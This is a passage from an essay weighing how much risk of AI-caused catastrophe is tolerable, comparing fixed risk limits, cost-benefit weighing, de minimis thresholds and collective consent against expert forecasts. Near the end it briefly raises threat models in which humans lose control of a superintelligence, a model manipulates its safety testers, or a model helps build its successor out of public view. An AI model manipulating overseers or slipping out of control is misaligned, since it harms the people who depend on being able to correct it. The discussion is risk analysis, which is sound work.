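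In this case, a 1 percent chance of death is far too much to risk for five minutes. For someone with 40 years left to live, that risk shortens life by almost five months on average, about 42,000 times what the jump would save. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge, accepting the driver's offer could be reasonable. So the comparison with AI depends heavily on what people would gain from it, and on whether they could get the same benefits more safely by waiting.

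Häggström reports a more permissive answer from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2023 gave his "Faust parameter" as 2 percent. A person's Faust parameter is the highest chance of extinction from AI they would accept before wanting to halt development. Aaronson reasons that humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

This argument can be put as an inequality. Let p be the chance that AI causes the disaster, b the chance that something else causes it if nobody builds advanced AI, and c the chance that something else causes it if people build advanced AI and it doesn't cause the disaster itself. Building AI lowers the total risk only if:

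p + (1 − p) × c < b

If AI would remove every other danger, a 2 percent risk from AI is worth taking when b, the risk from those dangers without AI, is above 2 percent. If AI would only halve that risk, b has to be above about 4 percent.

The 2026 panel's forecasts provide a rough test of Aaronson's argument. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from all causes and 10 percent from AI. Medians don't subtract exactly, but this suggests about 5 percent for everything else. Halving that risk would just about justify a 2 percent risk from AI, but even eliminating it would not justify a 10 percent risk. These figures are for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Aaronson was discussing extinction, which is presumably much less likely to come from other causes, so his argument is weaker there.

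The comparison should also include building AI more slowly. About 60 million people die each year. If, very optimistically, advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. So even someone with very high hopes for AI could favour delay if researchers would use the time to make it safer.

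Häggström gives no figure for his own Faust parameter, but he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and his limit far below that. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This demand is reasonable, since developers choose to create the risk and know the most about the systems, but it doesn't specify how small the risk must be.

Public opinion suggests a stricter limit than Aaronson's. In the lay surveys on negligible and intolerable risks, the typical respondent would strongly object to a lifetime risk of death above 1 in 570. Aaronson's 2 percent is 11 times as high. However, those surveys asked about a consumer product, and people might accept more risk from something that could cure diseases. More recent polls about AI don't provide a limit. In a US poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (The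 Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), but someone can want a slowdown without having a particular probability in mind.

### What each view implies

The table applies the main views to a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone. For each person, this is the same chance of death as one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in 20 chambers. The limits are illustrative. The first is HSE's upper limit for the public. The weighing row uses the earlier requirement that the good be ten times the burden, and the last row uses the formula in which the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths.

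| View | When development passes | Verdict at 5% | Do benefits to those at risk matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person | Below about 0.7% over 70 years | Fails | Only through exceptions |
| Weighing | At 1 in 1,000, if each person gains about five months of life | Passes only if each person gains about 20 years | Yes, they decide it |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in a million | Risk may be ignored below 1 in a million | Risk must be counted | Only once the risk counts |
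| Normality | If a catastrophe would need special explanation | Depends on the safeguards | No |
| Limit that falls with the number of deaths | Below 1.25 in 10¹⁶ | Fails | Only if they raise the limit |

Whether frontier AI development stays within a fixed limit can depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose the panel's catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum under its definition. If the risk is spread evenly across everyone and over the years to 2100, the median expert's figures amount to an individual risk of about 1 in 37,000 a year with slow progress and 1 in 7,500 with rapid progress. The slow-progress risk is within HSE's limit, though companies would still have to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. The rapid-progress risk is over the limit. A deadlier catastrophe would raise both risks, and if it killed everyone, both would exceed the limit.

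However, a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people would die at once. HSE also regards an accident that could kill 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 1 in 5,600 a year up to 2030 if progress is slow. That is just within the limit for 50 deaths, but this catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. A worldwide industry may deserve more leeway than a single chemical plant, but hardly enough to justify a similar limit for so many more deaths.

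Song's exceptions for consent, disaster prevention and reciprocity might let some developers exceed a fixed limit. Aaronson hopes AI will save us from other dangers, which could count as disaster prevention if those dangers are great enough. The reciprocity exception helps developers little, because even if a law allowed everybody to build frontier AI, a farmer in Malawi couldn't do so and would gain nothing from the permission.

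Häggström discusses Sven Ove Hansson's point that informed consent includes the right to opt out. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no project that affected everyone could go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't reduce the risk, and a vote in one country can't give consent for people in another.

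At the probabilities experts give, development is most likely to be permissible on the weighing view. For a person with 40 years left, a 5 percent chance of immediate death reduces life expectancy by two years. At the ten-to-one ratio used to illustrate McCarthy's view, each person would have to gain the equivalent of 20 years to justify the risk. But patients who choose a risky operation need only expect to be better off. If everyone at risk also shared the benefits and would accept the gamble, a ratio close to one might be enough, in which case a gain of slightly more than two years would justify the risk.

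People would not benefit equally. To break even at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a child with 70 years left would need to gain almost four extra years if the catastrophe doesn't happen, while an 80-year-old with eight years left would need only five months. An old person with a disease that AI might soon cure could reasonably favour going ahead, while a healthy child could do better by waiting for a safer version. Contractualists who consider each person's prospects would have to take the child's objection seriously even if the average person gained. The gains also count only if slower development would not provide them.

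Developers can't use the de minimis principle to justify the risk at the probabilities most experts give. Even 0.08 percent, the median estimate for slow progress up to 2030, is 800 times a cut-off of one in a million. The only version of the principle that might help them is the one for probabilities that people can't estimate, and it has the same fault here as in the case of the factory owner's untested chemical.

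Judging risks by normality gives different results for present systems and for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. If one did, that would need a special explanation. But Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better methods of making it pursue the aims its developers intend. If he is right, losing control would be a normal result that needed no special explanation. On Smith's view, building superintelligence in those conditions would infringe people's rights if the loss of control harmed them, whatever the exact probability.

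Developers could change this verdict with strong, well-tested safeguards, so that a catastrophe would require several of them to fail and would therefore need a special explanation. But as with the pistol's safety catch, that doesn't make the risk acceptable, since two safeguards that each fail independently one time in five would both fail 4 percent of the time.

The falling limit is the strictest. Barrington's filter has much the same effect, since a limit of 1 in 10,000 for killing one person becomes 1 in 80 trillion for killing eight billion. The median answers from the 2023 survey and the 2026 panel are billions of times higher than this, and no safety argument could credibly support a figure that low. Even if the limit stayed at one in a million, the median answers would exceed it. A defender of development would therefore have to argue that the limit should rise with the benefits,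 which makes the view much more like weighing.

### When experts disagree by orders of magnitude

All these verdicts depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction, and experts disagree about that chance more than they do about the risk from most hazards. Suppose half of them put it at 10 percent and the other half at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 1 in 1,000. Development is far more likely to pass a weighing test that uses the geometric mean.

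Someone who doesn't know which group is right should use the ordinary average, weighted by how much she trusts each group. If she gives the pessimists only a 10 percent chance of being right, her overall estimate is still about 1 percent. To get below 1 in 10,000, she has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that they are wrong. The geometric mean also has a practical flaw, because a single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some researchers in the 2023 survey gave that answer.

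The weighted average has the opposite problem, since one extreme forecast can dominate it. Giving Yampolskiy a 1 percent chance of being right adds a percentage point to the risk. Mangano made a similar objection about the Large Hadron Collider, but it is less convincing here because the concern extends beyond a few outsiders. The median researcher in 2023 gave 5 percent, and several of the highest estimates come from people who build the systems.

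Track records don't settle the matter either. Kauk notes that in a 2022 tournament on long-term threats to humanity, with 169 participants, specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave estimates of the risk from AI that differed by roughly a factor of ten. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

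Estimates from AI systems add little to the human ones. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. The models agreed with one another much more than the human researchers did, but 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Adding them to the human estimates would mostly count the same estimates twice.

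If the estimates can't be reconciled, it matters who has the burden of proof. A developer who wants to impose the risk should not be able to rely on the lowest credible estimate, just as a factory owner should not be able to choose the most reassuring toxicologist. But one frightened expert should not be able to stop every project either. A panel without a financial interest could give a range and explain what evidence would narrow it. If the range were 1 to 10 percent over 70 years, both ends would exceed a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but weighing the risk against the benefits might permit development at the low end and not at the high end.

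### One model or the whole enterprise

A risk limit also has to specify whether it applies to a single model or to frontier AI development as a whole. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, in the post that gave his estimate of over 10 percent, added that he considers the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve their successors. Someone could therefore approve every model so far and still think that frontier AI development as a whole is far too dangerous.

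Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each release. If a 2 percent risk of catastrophe is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from OpenAI's competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through 35 such releases without a catastrophe is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent. Keeping the total risk across all 35 releases at 2 percent would mean limiting the risk of each to about 1 in 1,700.

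However, the risks from different releases may not be independent. If the main question is whether current methods can control a superintelligence, most of the danger lies in the first model that becomes capable enough. Giving each release an equal share of the permitted risk would then be too strict for ordinary models and far too lenient for the dangerous one. A limit on the total risk from frontier AI development avoids this, but it raises the same problem as Stefánsson's farm chemicals, because someone has to divide the permitted risk among companies and among models that nobody has built yet.

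Developers sometimes suggest counting only the difference their own company makes to the risk. Clark said that AI development should slow down but saw international competition as an obstacle. If others will build the technology anyway, one company's withdrawal may hardly reduce the danger. Suppose the total risk is 10 percent if the company continues and 9.5 percent if it stops. Its contribution is still half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths. If the company is more careful than its competitors, its contribution could be negative, in which case continuing would make everyone safer.

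This defence is sound if its factual claims are true, but the industry's history gives reason for doubt. Häggström describes how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. In each case, people who thought they would be more responsible started another competing company. The defence also applies only to companies acting alone. If all of them could agree to slow down, or governments could make them, the relevant comparison would be with a world in which nobody was racing.

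It is therefore better to decide how much risk is tolerable for the enterprise as a whole, since that is the risk people bear. Individual models are more practical to inspect, but they can pose risks before release. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. Häggström adds that even safety testing exposes the testers to a model that might manipulate them. In the scenario Hubinger fears, a model could help build its successor before the public had access to either, so a limit that applied only at release would come too late.
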